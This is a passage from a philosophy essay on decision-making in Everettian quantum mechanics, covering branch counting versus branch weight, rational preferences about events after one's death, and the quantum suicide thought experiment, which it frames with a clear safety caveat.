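In *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*, Wallace tests whether branch number matters by imagining an agent who bets on a quantum measurement with two results, heads and tails. Someone proposes to hide a randomiser inside the measuring device. If the result is heads, the randomiser generates and displays a number from one to a million, which the agent doesn't care about and will probably never see. This would multiply the number of her successors who get heads by a million without changing anyone's winnings.

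Suppose heads and tails have weight 1/2 each. With the randomiser running, each of the million heads branches has a weight of 1/2,000,000, so heads still has a total weight of 1/2. As long as the number stays hidden, the weighted set of observation histories is the same as before, and the observation-centred rule requires the agent to be indifferent to the proposal. Someone who counts every branch equally will not be indifferent. If she is offered a bet that pays $1 on heads and loses $1,000 on tails, she will refuse it without the randomiser but accept it with the randomiser running, because a million successors then gain $1 and only one loses $1,000. Calculated by branch weight, the bet's expected value is −$499.50 in both cases.

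Wallace's quickest defence of indifference works only if an agent who faces a measurement should feel uncertain about which result she will see. The randomiser then also makes her uncertain about a number that doesn't matter to her, and decision theory trivially implies that dividing one outcome into equally valuable parts changes nothing. Greaves rejects the premise, arguing that an agent who knows the quantum state knows that one successor will see heads and another tails, which leaves her nothing to be uncertain about. Wallace therefore has two other defences that any Everettian can use.

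### Acting on a preference about branch number

One defence is that nobody could act on a preference about branch number. For an agent with this preference, the consequences of a choice would never settle, and she would have to work out how much branching each option would cause over the whole lifetime of the universe.

Wallace uses an example to answer the reply that a preference can be rational even if nobody can act on it. Suppose he says that, other things being equal, he wants to date someone with a prime number of atoms in their body. Nothing he could do would bring him even slightly closer to this goal. He will have to choose by other criteria, and it makes more sense to call those his actual desires. The example assumes that wanting something consists largely in being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about.

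Wilson (2013), in *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, accepts that this view would support Wallace, but only if no available act leads to more branching than any other, an assumption he calls branching homogeneity. Branching could happen everywhere and still happen more in some processes than in others. Chaotic processes are one of the main sources of decoherence, so a choice that affects where they occur might also affect how much branching follows. Wilson grants that nobody has yet found a natural way to measure amounts of branching, but he thinks someone might.

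Wallace also separates what an agent would prefer to do from what she would prefer to happen. She can wish for more branches, as people wish for many things outside their control, without violating branching indifference, which concerns only the acts available to her. The defence therefore depends on homogeneity, and the randomiser looks like a counterexample, since she could presumably choose whether to switch it on. Wallace says that she will branch in countless ways just by sitting in front of the device, even if she leaves it off. But that doesn't show that switching it on adds no branches. For that, he needs his other defence, that there is no total number of branches to add to.

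Wilson sees a positive reason to care about the amount of branching if acts can affect it. Imagine that God offers to create copies of our solar system in remote corners of the universe, where they would never affect us. Many theories of population ethics imply that we have a reason to accept, provided the inhabitants would be reasonably happy. It is not obvious why copies in other branches should count for less. An agent who took the comparison seriously might have to cause as much branching as she could, even at great personal sacrifice, so long as the extra people had lives at least barely worth living. Price's principle that anything real can be an object of preference also supports caring about other branches. The agent will never observe those branches, but she will never observe the distant solar systems either, and that seems a poor reason for turning down the offer.

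### Is there a number to care about?

Wallace's main defence is that there is no such thing as the number of branches. To count them, someone must decide how much interference between them to tolerate. Wallace imagines lowering the limit on overlap from $10^{-10^{10}}$ to nine-tenths of that. The change has no physical importance, but it could drastically alter the count. A tiny rotation of the set of states that the theorist uses to divide up the wavefunction could do the same.

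Wallace claims that branches do not have even a rough number. Trees in a wood do, since a forester can estimate how many there are even when unsure whether to count a few saplings. The pattern of branch weights, by contrast, is fairly robust under small changes of definition. If Wallace is right, the "million" heads branches belong to a simplified model, and a real randomiser would not multiply the agent's successors by a million or any other number.

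Wilson objects that if claims about the number of branches are never true, then "How many people are there?" has no true answer either, unless the speaker means only the people in one branch. He considers this result close to a refutation of any theory that implies it. He prefers to say that the number of branches is indeterminate, just as the exact moment when a man becomes bald is indeterminate. A man can definitely prefer a full head of hair to baldness even though there are borderline cases. Similarly, there is definitely more than one branch, and someone who values copies of herself can prefer a situation that definitely contains more of them.

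This shows that a preference about branch number can make sense, but an agent could rarely act on it. She may know that two acts both lead to more than one branch without knowing which leads to more. She can choose between them on this basis only if one act leads to more branches on every acceptable way of dividing up the wavefunction, and Wilson's argument doesn't establish that switching on the randomiser would do so.

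Wilson's own defence of branching indifference applies whether or not anyone can count branches. He treats each branch as a complete possible world. "Actual" works like "here", in that each speaker uses it for their own world. Wilson takes branches to be separate all along and exactly alike until their results differ, whereas on the usual picture they share a past and then split. The agent is in one of these worlds and doesn't know which. Adding the randomiser multiplies the ways heads could come about, but the agent cares only about whether heads is actual, and the number of ways has no bearing on that. God's copies of the solar system would be part of the actual world, so Wilson can value them and still be indifferent to branching.

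The defence depends on the moral assumption that we should care only about what is actual. The people in other branches exist on Wilson's view too, and a utilitarian who wants as much good as possible, wherever it occurs, will say that their pain still matters. Wilson sides with the philosopher David Lewis, who believed that all possible worlds are real and dismissed such a universal ethics as a philosopher's invention. Readers who don't share that attitude have little reason to accept the defence. The defence also doesn't depend on what the agent can observe. If a screen could show her exactly how many heads branches there were, Wilson would have the same reason for telling her to ignore the number.

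### Khawaja's case for counting

Khawaja argues in *Conquering Mount Everett* that a rational agent may count branches. The simplest counting rule, which gives every branch equal probability, can make an agent's probabilities change even when she has seen nothing new. Suppose a measurement produces one "up" branch and one "down" branch, and a second measurement then splits only the "up" branch in two. An agent who keeps her eyes closed throughout will give "up" a probability of 1/2 after the first measurement and 2/3 after the second.

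Sebens and Carroll don't think Wallace's complaint about this shift refutes the rule, but they show that someone could exploit an agent who follows it. Before the second measurement, the agent might accept a bet that costs 15 dollars on "up" and pays 15 on "down". Afterwards, she might accept one that pays 10 dollars on "up" and costs 20 on "down". Each bet looks fair to her when she accepts it, but together they lose her five dollars in every branch.

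Khawaja avoids the shift by fixing the time of the count. Under Indexed Branch-Counting, the agent counts the branches that exist when she observes the result, and her confidence in heads should equal the fraction of them that are heads branches. One argument for the rule is that it makes her successors' beliefs as accurate as possible. Suppose that $m$ of $n$ branches are heads branches, and let $\delta$ be her confidence in heads. Her squared error is $(1-\delta)^2$ in each heads branch and $\delta^2$ in every other, so the total is

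$$m(1-\delta)^2+(n-m)\,\delta^2$$

The total error is smallest when $\delta=m/n$. If the randomiser runs before the agent looks, $m$ is a million and $n$ is a million and one. A confidence of 1/2 then gives a total error of about 250,000, while Khawaja's rule gives about 1.

But the total treats all successors alike. If we multiply the error in each branch by that branch's weight, the total becomes $\tfrac12(1-\delta)^2+\tfrac12\delta^2$, and the best confidence is 1/2 again. We therefore cannot use the calculation to decide between number and weight. Khawaja recognises that the unweighted sum is the contentious step and defends it separately. A second argument for the rule starts from exchangeability, the principle that an agent's probabilities should depend on how often each result occurs, not on the order. Khawaja applies this principle to arrangements of observers across branches, and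 each branch again gets the same probability.

Khawaja isn't much worried that there is no definite number of branches. Objective chances may also be vague, and nobody concludes that they should stop guiding our beliefs. A branch counter could adopt a range of probabilities instead of a single one, or she could accept only those claims about rational belief that hold on every acceptable definition of a branch. Khawaja argues that "do not follow the Born rule" is one such claim, because the ratio of heads branches to tails branches doesn't vary with the weights on any acceptable definition. This answers the charge that branch counting is meaningless. But if small changes in the definition change the count as drastically as Wallace thinks, the range of probabilities may be too wide to help anyone choose a bet.

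The philosopher Simon Saunders has tried to make branch counting agree with the Born rule. In *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2021), he criticises the older rule because it counts a branch in full however small its amplitude, then suddenly stops counting it when the amplitude reaches zero. He instead divides the wavefunction into branches of equal amplitude and counts those. In *Finite frequentism explains quantum probability*, he calls the older rule an aberration because, he argues, the aim is to count the microscopic states that correspond to each result, not the results themselves.

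Khawaja sees nothing wrong with a jump in the rule for belief, since the physics goes on as before. Khawaja also objects that decoherence already determines the boundaries between branches, at least roughly, and the resulting branches do not have equal amplitudes. According to *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025), Saunders's rule follows neither from his own conception of probability nor from the core postulates of quantum mechanics. Someone who doubts that weight matters could therefore reasonably ask why equal amplitudes should define the units.

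### The dilemma about weight

Khawaja's defence of the unweighted sum applies to preferences as well as beliefs. A successor in a branch of tiny weight has the same nervous system as one in a heavy branch, and an injury hurts both equally. If weight affected how things felt, people would notice when they branched. An agent who wants to avoid pain therefore seems to have no reason to mind it less in a light branch. Under the Born rule, she might have to accept unbearable pain for millions of low-weight successors in return for a benefit to a handful of high-weight ones. Vaidman has suggested that weight measures how much a world exists. Khawaja replies by quoting Vaidman's statement that a neutron with a tiny measure of existence moves exactly like any other.

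Two lotteries show where this leads. Lottery A gives a weight of 0.99 to winning 1,000 dollars and 0.01 to winning nothing. Lottery B gives a weight of 0.01 to winning and 0.99 to winning nothing. Each leads to one successor who wins and one who doesn't. Leaving aside their memory of the choice, neither successor can tell which lottery she was in. Let $H_A$ be the set of observation histories that occur in at least one branch if the agent chooses A:

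$$H_A=\{h : w_A(h)>0\}$$

Then $H_A=H_B$. If the agent should ignore everything that no successor can detect, she should be indifferent between the lotteries. But weighted by branch weight, A is worth 990 dollars on average and B only 10. Someone who would not pay a cent to swap B for A has stopped using the Born rule to guide her actions.

If unobservability is enough to justify indifference, an agent must be indifferent to branch weight as well as to phase and branch number. Making an exception for weight therefore requires some other principle. The observation-centred rule compares options by $w_A(h)$ and not by $H_A$, so it makes weight an exception by definition without explaining why it should be one.

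Belief raises the same problem. If successors give every branch the same probability because they cannot detect branch weights, the weights become irrelevant. *Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation* (2017) calls this result disastrous for Everett's theory. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* rejects the inference from ignorance to equal probabilities. Not knowing which of two distinguishable possibilities is true does not show that they are equally likely, and treating them as equally likely requires a physical reason. This removes an argument for ignoring weight but does not explain why weight should count.

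### Frequencies as evidence of weight

An Everettian might escape the dilemma by denying that weight is unobservable. If a physicist measures 100 identically prepared electrons and gets "up" 90 times, she will infer that "up" has a weight of about 0.9. The trouble is that in Everett's theory every possible sequence of 100 results occurs, whatever the weight of "up" may be. Treat each sequence as a single branch for simplicity, and let $w$ be the weight of "up" in one measurement. The number of sequences with $k$ "ups", and their total weight, are

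$$N(k)=\binom{100}{k},\qquad W(k)=\binom{100}{k}\,w^k(1-w)^{100-k}$$

The number does not depend on $w$. If $w=0.9$, the sequences with at least 80 "ups" have more than 99.9 per cent of the weight but are fewer than one in a billion of all sequences. A physicist who gave every sequence equal importance would expect about 50 "ups" for any value of $w$ between zero and one. She can expect about 90 only if she already gives less importance to branches with low weight, which the frequencies were supposed to justify.

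Wallace acknowledges this charge of circularity but points out that it applies equally to attempts to define probability by frequency in a single world. A fair coin could land heads every time in a long run of tosses, and the frequency theorist can say only that this is very improbable. The comparison is fair, but Wallace grants that it is "cold comfort" if everyone's theory of probability is incoherent, so he turns to decision theory.

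The physicist Adrian Kent takes this charge further in *One world versus many* (2009). He distinguishes between using a branch's weight to decide how much an agent should care about her successor there and using it to decide how much the observations made there should count when scientists test the theory. A reason for the first use is not automatically a reason for the second. In his view, Everettians who merely postulate that low-weight observations don't count are deciding by fiat whose evidence to ignore.

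An agent who has an independent reason to let weight guide her can learn the weights from observed frequencies, but she could not learn the relative phase of two decohered branches from any such record. By a branch counter's standards, the results in every physics laboratory are very untypical of what Everett's theory predicts, so she should doubt the theory before she starts betting by the number of branches. Khawaja also presents branch counting as a problem for Everettians, not as a guide to betting.

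### Caring in proportion to weight

Greaves offers a reason to let weight guide choices that does not start from observation. In her example, an agent must decide whether to sign a form before a spin measurement. If she signs, her "up" successor will be force-fed olives, which she hates, and her "down" successor will get chocolate. If she doesn't sign, nobody gets anything. Let the utilities be −1 for olives, 1 for chocolate and 0 for nothing. The value of signing is then

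$$w_{\text{down}}-w_{\text{up}}$$

If "down" has a weight of 0.7, signing is worth 0.4, so she should sign. On Greaves's account, she should sign because she cares more about her "down" successor. She is not more likely to become that successor, since she will have both successors.

Greaves thinks that no argument compels the agent to care more about heavier branches, and that none may be needed. She compares weight with personal identity. On the account she favours, an earlier and a later person are the same person because certain causal and psychological relations connect them. If someone asks why those relations should matter to self-interest, the only answer is that self-interest is caring about people connected to oneself in this way. Greaves suggests that caring about branches according to their weight is similarly part of what rationality is in a branching world. She is willing to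 say that more of the agent's future lies in a heavier branch, but not that the people there are more real.

She also argues that sensible alternatives are hard to find. Suppose an agent cares about branches in proportion to the square of their weight. Two branches of weight 1/2 then matter equally. If one of them is divided into two branches of weight 1/4, the squares are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/16, so the undivided branch now gets two-thirds of the agent's concern, even if the division is only a finer way of describing the same state. Branch number has the same problem, but weight does not, because 1/4 and 1/4 add up to 1/2.

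This is the best reason for treating weight differently from branch number, and it doesn't depend on what successors can see. It gives an agent good reason, though not proof, to use weight if she wants to divide her concern among branches and doesn't want the result to depend on how she describes them. It doesn't show that she must rank whole wavefunctions by adding up her concern for their parts, which is the step Price rejects.

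Kent finds it strange to postulate a caring measure at all. Agents can use a physical theory to work out how to achieve their goals, but he doubts that such a theory can also set the goals. Greaves hopes that the measure can also do Kent's second job, which is to make experimental results count as evidence. An agent who cares about her successors in proportion to their branch weights will use those weights as betting odds. If results change her confidence in the theory in a way that violates Bayes's rule, a bookmaker can sell her a set of bets that loses money in every branch. Greaves concedes that this argument doesn't work against someone whose confidence in the theory never changes, and she presents the link between caring and evidence as a conjecture.

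*The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) identifies objective probability with branch weight. It suggests that Everettians may be able to derive Lewis's "principal principle" (roughly, that confidence should match known chances) from much weaker assumptions than a single-world theory needs. Weight would then matter for the same reason that chance does. This would give an agent a reason to prefer lottery A without simply postulating that agents should care about weight, but the derivation's premises are as open to dispute as those of Wallace's proof.

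Greaves's measure discounts utility from any source in a future branch, whether or not it concerns the agent's successors. Price counts this among the strengths of her approach. The widow can use the measure for her granddaughter's inheritance and for branches where she herself is no longer alive.

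## Caring about what happens after one's death

The widow's wish for her granddaughter is ordinary. People write wills, buy life insurance and worry about how their children will manage in old age, although they will observe none of the results. If even one such preference is rational, then agents need not ignore a difference just because they cannot observe it.

### A counterexample to required indifference

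The argument has three premises:

1. Some people prefer one course of events after their death to another, even when their own observations will be the same either way.
2. At least some of these preferences are not irrational.
3. If rationality required indifference to every difference that an agent cannot observe, all of these preferences would be irrational.

Rationality therefore does not require an agent to ignore differences it cannot observe. A critic has to deny that any of the preferences about what happens after one's death is rational, since the other two premises are hard to dispute.

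Life insurance shows how demanding the requirement would be. Suppose two insurers each charge a father 300 dollars a year. One will pay his children 200,000 dollars when he dies. Just before signing, he learns that the other will have gone bankrupt by then. The observation-centred rule sets aside his memory of the choice and any peace of mind it brings, so it requires him to be indifferent between the two policies. If the second insurer cut its price by a dollar, a father who cared only about his own observations and liked having money to spend would prefer its policy, though he would have no reason to buy either.

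His children will at least notice whether the money arrives, so a critic could propose a weaker requirement, that an agent should be indifferent to whatever no conscious being will observe. But in *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat*, the philosopher David Papineau says that he could care about his secret garden flourishing after his death, even if he knew that no conscious being would ever enjoy it. He calls such a concern cogent, if slightly unusual, and uses it against the idea that only experiences have value, which he suspects lies behind an argument about quantum suicide. Fewer people share this attachment than want their children to do well, so the example is less persuasive than that of a will. But it is hard to say what mistake the gardener is making, since he has his facts right and doesn't expect to enjoy the flowers.

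*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* defends the view that an agent may disregard branches where she is dead, but it concedes the point about the garden. It replaces the principle that Papineau attacked with a narrower one, which covers only the utility an agent derives from personal experience. The narrower principle excludes things she would care about whether or not she experienced them, such as her family's grief, so it does not imply that the gardener or the widow should be indifferent.

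Another objection is that a preference disappears with the person who has it, leaving nobody for the outcome to satisfy. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, points out that only some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone may want to swim when the moon rises only if she still feels like swimming then. If she believes that death is the end, her wishes about events after her death cannot be conditional in this way, because she has them while knowing that she won't have them when the time comes. The widow also acts on a present desire when she signs her will. Whether other people should respect the past desires of the dead is a separate question.

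### Can unexperienced events be good or bad for someone?

Epicurus gave the classic argument for the opposite view in his *Letter to Menoeceus*. He wrote that death is nothing to us, because "good and evil imply awareness, and death is the privation of all awareness". By the time death comes, we no longer exist. He added that it is groundless to be distressed by the prospect of something that causes no distress when it is present. This extends the argument to everything that happens after death. If the cousin gets the widow's money, the widow will feel nothing, so by the same reasoning she has no grounds for minding now.

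The Roman poet Lucretius defended the Epicurean view by arguing that the time after our death mirrors the endless time before our birth, which is nothing to us (translated in Rabenberg's *Lucretian Puzzles*, 2021). Nagel (1970), in *Death*, replies that the two periods differ, because a man who had not died when he did would have gone on living, but nobody could have come into existence much earlier than he did and still been the same person. For wills, the comparison fails for a simpler reason, which is that people do have preferences about events before their birth. Someone may wish that her grandparents had not lived through a famine, and she makes no plans about it only because she cannot change the past.

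Nagel also attacks the assumption that nothing can be bad for a person unless he finds it unpleasant. He imagines a man whose friends betray him, and whose acquaintances ridicule him behind his back and despise him while treating him politely. The assumption implies that the man has had no misfortune if he never suffers as a result, and that an executor who ignores a dead man's wishes does him no injury. Defenders of the assumption say that betrayal is bad because people suffer when they find out about it. Nagel suggests that the betrayal itself is the misfortune, which would explain why finding out about it hurts.

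Nagel gives a harder case, in which a brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant. The patient doesn't mind, and a custodian meets all his needs. Most people would still call this a disaster for him. Nagel argues that we pity the person he was and could have gone on being, so we cannot judge his misfortune from his present state of mind alone. Nagel concludes that what happens to a person can include events outside the boundaries of his life, and that breaking a deathbed promise injures the dead.

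Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asks whether you would spend your life floating in a tank, connected to a machine that gave you any experiences you wanted. You might believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend, and you would not know you were in the tank. Nozick thinks we would refuse, and concludes that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. We want to do certain things as well as experience doing them, and we want contact with reality. *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) suggests that the passage may work as a Rorschach test, since readers find different arguments in it.

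Refusing the machine does not break the observation-centred rule, because life in the tank would contain different experiences from life outside it. But if the machine reproduced exactly the experiences that the person would otherwise have had, the rule would require her not to care whether she entered the tank. Rabenberg defends a modest principle that would let her care, namely that people typically have good reason to hope that they are not seriously mistaken about their own lives. He allows that someone might rationally accept such a mistake in exchange for a thousand years of blissful illusion, but she would gain nothing from the altered machine.

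Some theories of well-being keep the Epicurean restriction. Parfit's appendix *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) describes one, Preference-Hedonism, which counts only a person's preferences about features of her life that she can detect by introspection. A rival, the Success Theory, counts all her preferences about her own life, including a wish not to be deceived. Objective list theories go further and count being deceived as bad for her regardless of her preferences.

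Parfit compares the first two theories by imagining a father in exile who can never hear from his children again. He tried to bring them up well, but his mistakes leave one of them unemployable and turn another into a petty thief. Preference-Hedonism implies that nothing bad has happened to the father, while the Success Theory implies that his life has gone worse because he wanted to be a successful parent and was not. Parfit adds that if the father's ignorance is irrelevant, his death must be irrelevant too, since it only guarantees that he will never find out.

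### What benefits a person and what she has reason to want

If Epicurus is right, nothing that happens after the widow's death can be good or bad for her. That would make it irrational for her to care about the inheritance only if a rational person wants nothing except what is good for herself. Heathwood notes in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* that Parfit begins his book by distinguishing what one has reason to do from what is in one's self-interest.

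Parfit's example of a stranger on a train shows why the distinction matters. He imagines a woman telling him about her ambitions, and her hopes and fears about achieving them. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire will not last. Parfit uses the example to show that a person can want something to happen whether or not they will still want it later. In another version, the stranger has a disease that doctors believe is fatal, and he wants her to recover. She later does, but he never hears about it. Parfit finds it implausible that her recovery makes his own life go better, so he rejects the theory that fulfilling any of a person's desires benefits that person. His desire for her recovery was still reasonable, which shows that a preference can be reasonable even if fulfilling it does nothing for the person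 who has it.

Parfit gives a similar example about events after death. One of his strongest desires is that Venice never be destroyed. Under the Success Theory, a flood that destroyed the city after his death would not be bad for him, because his desire was about Venice and not about his own life. But if he had spent fifty years trying to save the city, the theory implies that the flood would make his life a failure in one of the ways he cared about most. He thinks that both this claim and its denial are defensible. We can decide whether he could rationally leave money to preserve Venice without settling which is right.

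Parfit argues against the view that self-interest is the only rational concern. Defenders of this view reject the moralist's demand for equal concern for everyone by saying that each person may act from her own point of view. Parfit replies that if a reason can apply to only one person, it can also apply to that person at only one time. An agent may then act on what she cares about now, which may include people she loves and causes she supports. If reasons must instead be the same for everyone, she has to give weight to other people's lives as well as her own. Neither alternative limits her concern to what she will observe in her lifetime.

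A defender of self-interest who rejects the comparison between persons and times must explain why it matters so much who has a desire but not at all when they have it. Parfit accepts that some desires may be irrational, such as wanting to stay down a cave longer than anyone else. A wish for one's granddaughter to be comfortably off does not look like that kind of desire.

### Real provision or a pill

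Another reply accepts that planning for one's death is rational but denies that it reflects concern for unobserved events. On this view, parents buy life insurance for the comfort of believing that their children will be safe, which they enjoy while alive. Their behaviour would then be consistent with caring only about their own experiences.

To separate the comfort from the provision, suppose a mother has $50,000. She can put it in trust for her daughter, or spend it on a pill that will make her believe for the rest of her life that she did. She will forget taking the pill, and her experiences after the choice will be the same either way. If she wanted only comfort, she would be indifferent between the two, and a one-dollar discount on the pill would be enough to make her buy it. Presumably most parents would choose the trust.

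Let $B$ be 1 if the mother believes that the trust exists and 0 if she doesn't, and let $P$ be 1 if it really exists and 0 if it doesn't. In a simple model, her utility is

$$u=cB+dP$$

where $c$ is the value she puts on the comfort and $d$ is the value she puts on the provision. The trust gives her $c+d$ and the pill gives her $c$, so she prefers the trust whenever $d$ is greater than zero. The comfort theory implies that $d$ is zero.

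A harsher choice lets us compare the sizes of the two values. Suppose the trust now comes with a different pill, one that makes her believe she left her daughter nothing. The trust is then worth only $d$, and the comforting pill is still worth $c$. A mother who chooses the trust will spend years blaming herself for a failure that never happened. Some devoted parents might be unable to face this and choose the comforting pill. That would show that they value the comfort more than the provision, but not that the provision is worth nothing to them.

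A defender of the comfort theory could say that the mother refuses the comforting pill only because she would feel guilty about taking it. Nozick answered a similar objection to his machine by asking what a few moments of distress are compared with a lifetime of bliss. The guilt also needs an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an egoist who claims that a soldier's apparently unselfish act was an attempt to avoid guilt. Its reply is that feeling guilty may presuppose a desire to do what is right, which is not a desire about oneself. Similarly, the mother would have little to feel guilty about unless she already cared what happened to her daughter.

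Her comfort depends on the same concern. In a 1989 version of his argument, Nozick describes a man who is happy because he falsely believes that his critics admire his work and his family love him. The man takes pleasure in these things because he thinks they are real, and he wants them to be real. Nozick says that few of us would wish such a life on our own children. Parfit makes a related point about a scientist whose strongest desire is to solve a certain problem. Knowing that she has solved it feels the same as falsely believing that she has, but only knowing gives her what she wanted.

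The comfort theorist might respond by counting the satisfaction of any preference as self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this makes psychological egoism, the theory that people always act in their own interest, trivially true. The response would also give the mother no reason to take the pill, since she wants the trust.

Taking the pill need not be irrational, since an agent who cares only about her own experiences can take it without contradicting herself. The argument that rationality does not require indifference depends only on the claim that a mother who refuses the pill can also be rational.

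### Why phases are different

None of this gives the physicist a reason to care about the minus sign in her electron's state. The widow's preference is easy to understand for reasons that do not apply to the relative phase of two branches after decoherence. Her granddaughter will observe whether the money arrives, and it will affect her life. The widow can also use evidence to get what she wants, for instance by finding out how courts interpret wills and asking whether her granddaughter is careful with money.

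| Object of the preference | Does anyone else observe it? | Does it affect anyone's life? | Can the agent use evidence to influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The widow's savings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Papineau's secret garden | No | Only the plants' | Yes |
| A phase that Wigner can test | Yes | Yes, if he pays out on the result | Yes, with his equipment |
| A phase after decoherence that nobody can test | No | No | No |

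The garden is the closest of these cases to an undetectable phase, because nobody will see it and no person's life depends on it. If the gardener's preference is reasonable, then a preference can be reasonable without an observer or a beneficiary. But he knows from watching the garden through dry summers which plants need water, and he can pay for an automatic sprinkler that will keep running after he dies. Anyone who climbed over the wall could check whether it was working. His wish is therefore a real desire even on Wallace's view that wanting something is largely a matter of being disposed to bring it about.

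The physicist can change a phase, but she cannot steer it. By preparing the electron with the minus sign, she adds half a turn to whatever the phase of her branches would otherwise have been. She doesn't know what that would have been, because the phase turns too fast for anyone to track. Suppose that she does care about phases and gives each phase $\theta$ a value $g(\theta)$. If she considers every phase equally likely, then

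$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi} g(\theta+\pi)\,d\theta=\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi} g(\theta)\,d\theta$$

The left side is the expected value with the minus sign and the right side is the expected value without it. They are equal for any $g$, because adding half a turn to a completely unknown angle leaves it completely unknown. She can still prefer some phases to others, but this gives her no reason to choose either preparation. Similarly, a widow may care who inherits, but if her solicitor will toss a coin before reading the will and swap the two names if it lands heads, it doesn't matter which name she writes.

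A defender of indifference could use these differences to state a narrower principle, that an agent should ignore whatever nobody will ever be able to detect. The examples of wills and the garden do not refute this principle, but the defender would still have to argue for it separately, and it leaves the problem of branch weight unsolved.

The analogy does refute the broader claim that an agent must be indifferent to a difference merely because she will never observe it. A single case in which someone rationally makes a will is a counterexample, even if wills have little in common with branch phases. But an argument for caring about phases would have to show that they share whatever makes the widow's preference reasonable, and the obvious explanation of her preference is that she loves her granddaughter.

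## The quantum suicide thought experiment

In the quantum suicide thought experiment, an agent's survival depends on a quantum event. She survives unharmed in some branches and dies at once in all the others. Unlike the widow, she cares only about what she herself will observe. Philosophers use the case to examine what a decision rule recommends when an agent has no successor in some of her future branches.

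The thought experiment tests decision rules, and it gives nobody a reason to risk their life. Everett's theory may be false. Even if it is true, the agent dies in some branches, and the people who love her grieve there. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, calls it a dangerous mistake to infer from the theory that the agent is certain to survive. Anyone drawn to the idea because they are thinking about suicide should talk to someone they trust, a doctor, or a crisis line.

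### Earlier versions

The idea predates its first publication. According to Mallah, Everett believed something like it, possibly as early as 1957, but did not publicise it. Everett's biographers disagree about whether he believed it. *Quantum Immortality and Non-Classical Logic* (2020) notes that he never formally defined such an experiment.

David Lewis came to the idea through science fiction. The University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction Part 2* quotes a 2001 letter in which he dates his view to about 1960. He had read a story about a company that claimed to sell travel by matter transmitter but really copied its customers and killed the originals. In a 1998 draft, Lewis wrote that the company's practice did not seem very wicked to him. He reasoned that if one branch of him would reach Melbourne without a 17-hour flight and the other would end immediately, he should anticipate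 only the arrival, because the other branch would have no experiences.

In Larry Niven's story *All the Myriad Ways* (1968), characters decide that their choices make no difference, since every possible choice happens in some world. David Lewis rejected that argument, which would make people indifferent between all their options. The quantum suicide argument resembles it but differs in recommending one option over another.

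The physicist Euan Squires published a version of the thought experiment in his 1986 book *The Mystery of the Quantum World*. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* describes this version as a game in which a measurement either kills the player instantly or leaves him alive. Squires noted that the player should always expect to survive, because survival is the only result he could observe. Hans Moravec and Bruno Marchal published their own versions in the next two years.

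The physicist Max Tegmark gave the best-known version in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (1997). He wanted to know whether any experiment could distinguish many-worlds quantum mechanics from its main rivals, which predict the same results for ordinary measurements. In his version the quantum event happens repeatedly, and the observer survives each round with a weight of one half. If the quantum state collapses, she should expect to survive a round or two at best and then perceive nothing. Tegmark argued that if it never collapses, exactly one observer has perceptions both before and after each round, so she is certain to perceive her own survival.

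After ten rounds, the branch with the survivor has a weight of 1/1,024. In the rest of the quantum state, her assistant sees her dead. So even if the survivor could learn something about physics, she could never convince anyone else. Tegmark later changed his mind and concluded that the observer should expect only the ordinary chance of surviving.

### Peter Lewis's box

Tegmark's question was about evidence, but Peter Lewis (2000), in *What is it like to be Schrodinger's cat?*, turned the case into a problem about choice. In Lewis's example, as Papineau describes it in a reply, someone invites you to join Schrödinger's cat in its box for an hour. There is a 50 per cent chance that a radioactive atom will decay during that time, which would kill everything in the box. If you refuse, there is a significant chance that you will receive an unpleasant but not life-threatening punishment. Lewis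 also specifies that you do not care about the suffering of friends and relatives who might mourn you.

He directed the argument at the many-minds interpretation, a variant of Everett's theory that describes branching in terms of what observers experience. He says it applies to many-worlds theories too. He accepts that if you stay outside and bet on whether the cat lives, you should weigh your successors' winnings by the usual probabilities.

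Inside the box, you will have a successor only if the atom does not decay. Peter Lewis argues that you must therefore count only the outcomes in which you have a successor, and rescale their probabilities to add up to one. There is only one such outcome, so on his argument you should be 100 per cent confident of coming out unharmed.

Entering looks attractive only because of the punishment. Without it, your successors would be unharmed whether you entered or refused, and you would have no reason to prefer either. Suppose the punishment would lower your utility by $c$ units, and you have a probability $q$ of receiving it if you refuse. Refusing lowers your utility by $qc$ on average, while entering doesn't lower your only successor's utility. By this reasoning, which leaves out the 50 per cent chance of death, you should enter if $qc$ is greater than zero, so even a small chance of a mild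 punishment would be enough.

Peter Lewis presents this as an absurd consequence of the theory. David Lewis drew the same consequence from theories without collapse in a lecture in Canberra in June 2001. But Papineau reports that David Lewis thought it was a reason to wish such theories false, which is different from a reason to believe them false.

### The argument in steps

Put in the first person, the reasoning is:

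1. Only what I will observe matters to my choice.
2. I will observe nothing in branches where I am dead.
3. Some branch contains a living successor of mine.
4. Therefore, I should rank my options by the surviving branches alone.

An agent can be rational without accepting premise 1, as the widow's will shows. But an agent might have preferences that fit the premise, and the argument is supposed to establish what follows from them.

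Premise 2 assumes that there is no life after death. *Expecting Immortality* (2007), a blog post on David Lewis's lecture, quotes his remark that nobody should expect the experience of being dead, because "there is no such experience." The post notes that an agent in a branching world also has many branches that end, and raises the question of whether she could spread her expectations over those branches too, by expecting no further experiences there.

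Everett's theory is needed for premise 3. Let $s_A$ be the total weight of the branches in which the agent survives if she chooses option A. The survival-conditioned rule adds up the weighted utilities of those branches and divides by their total weight:

$$V(A)=\frac{1}{s_A}\sum_{i\ \text{alive}}|\alpha_i|^2\,u(o_i)$$

The formula is undefined when $s_A$ is zero, because nobody is left to average over. Someone who believes in a single world could replace the weights with chances and get the same number, but it would describe a survivor who might never exist, whereas in a branching world the survivor certainly exists.

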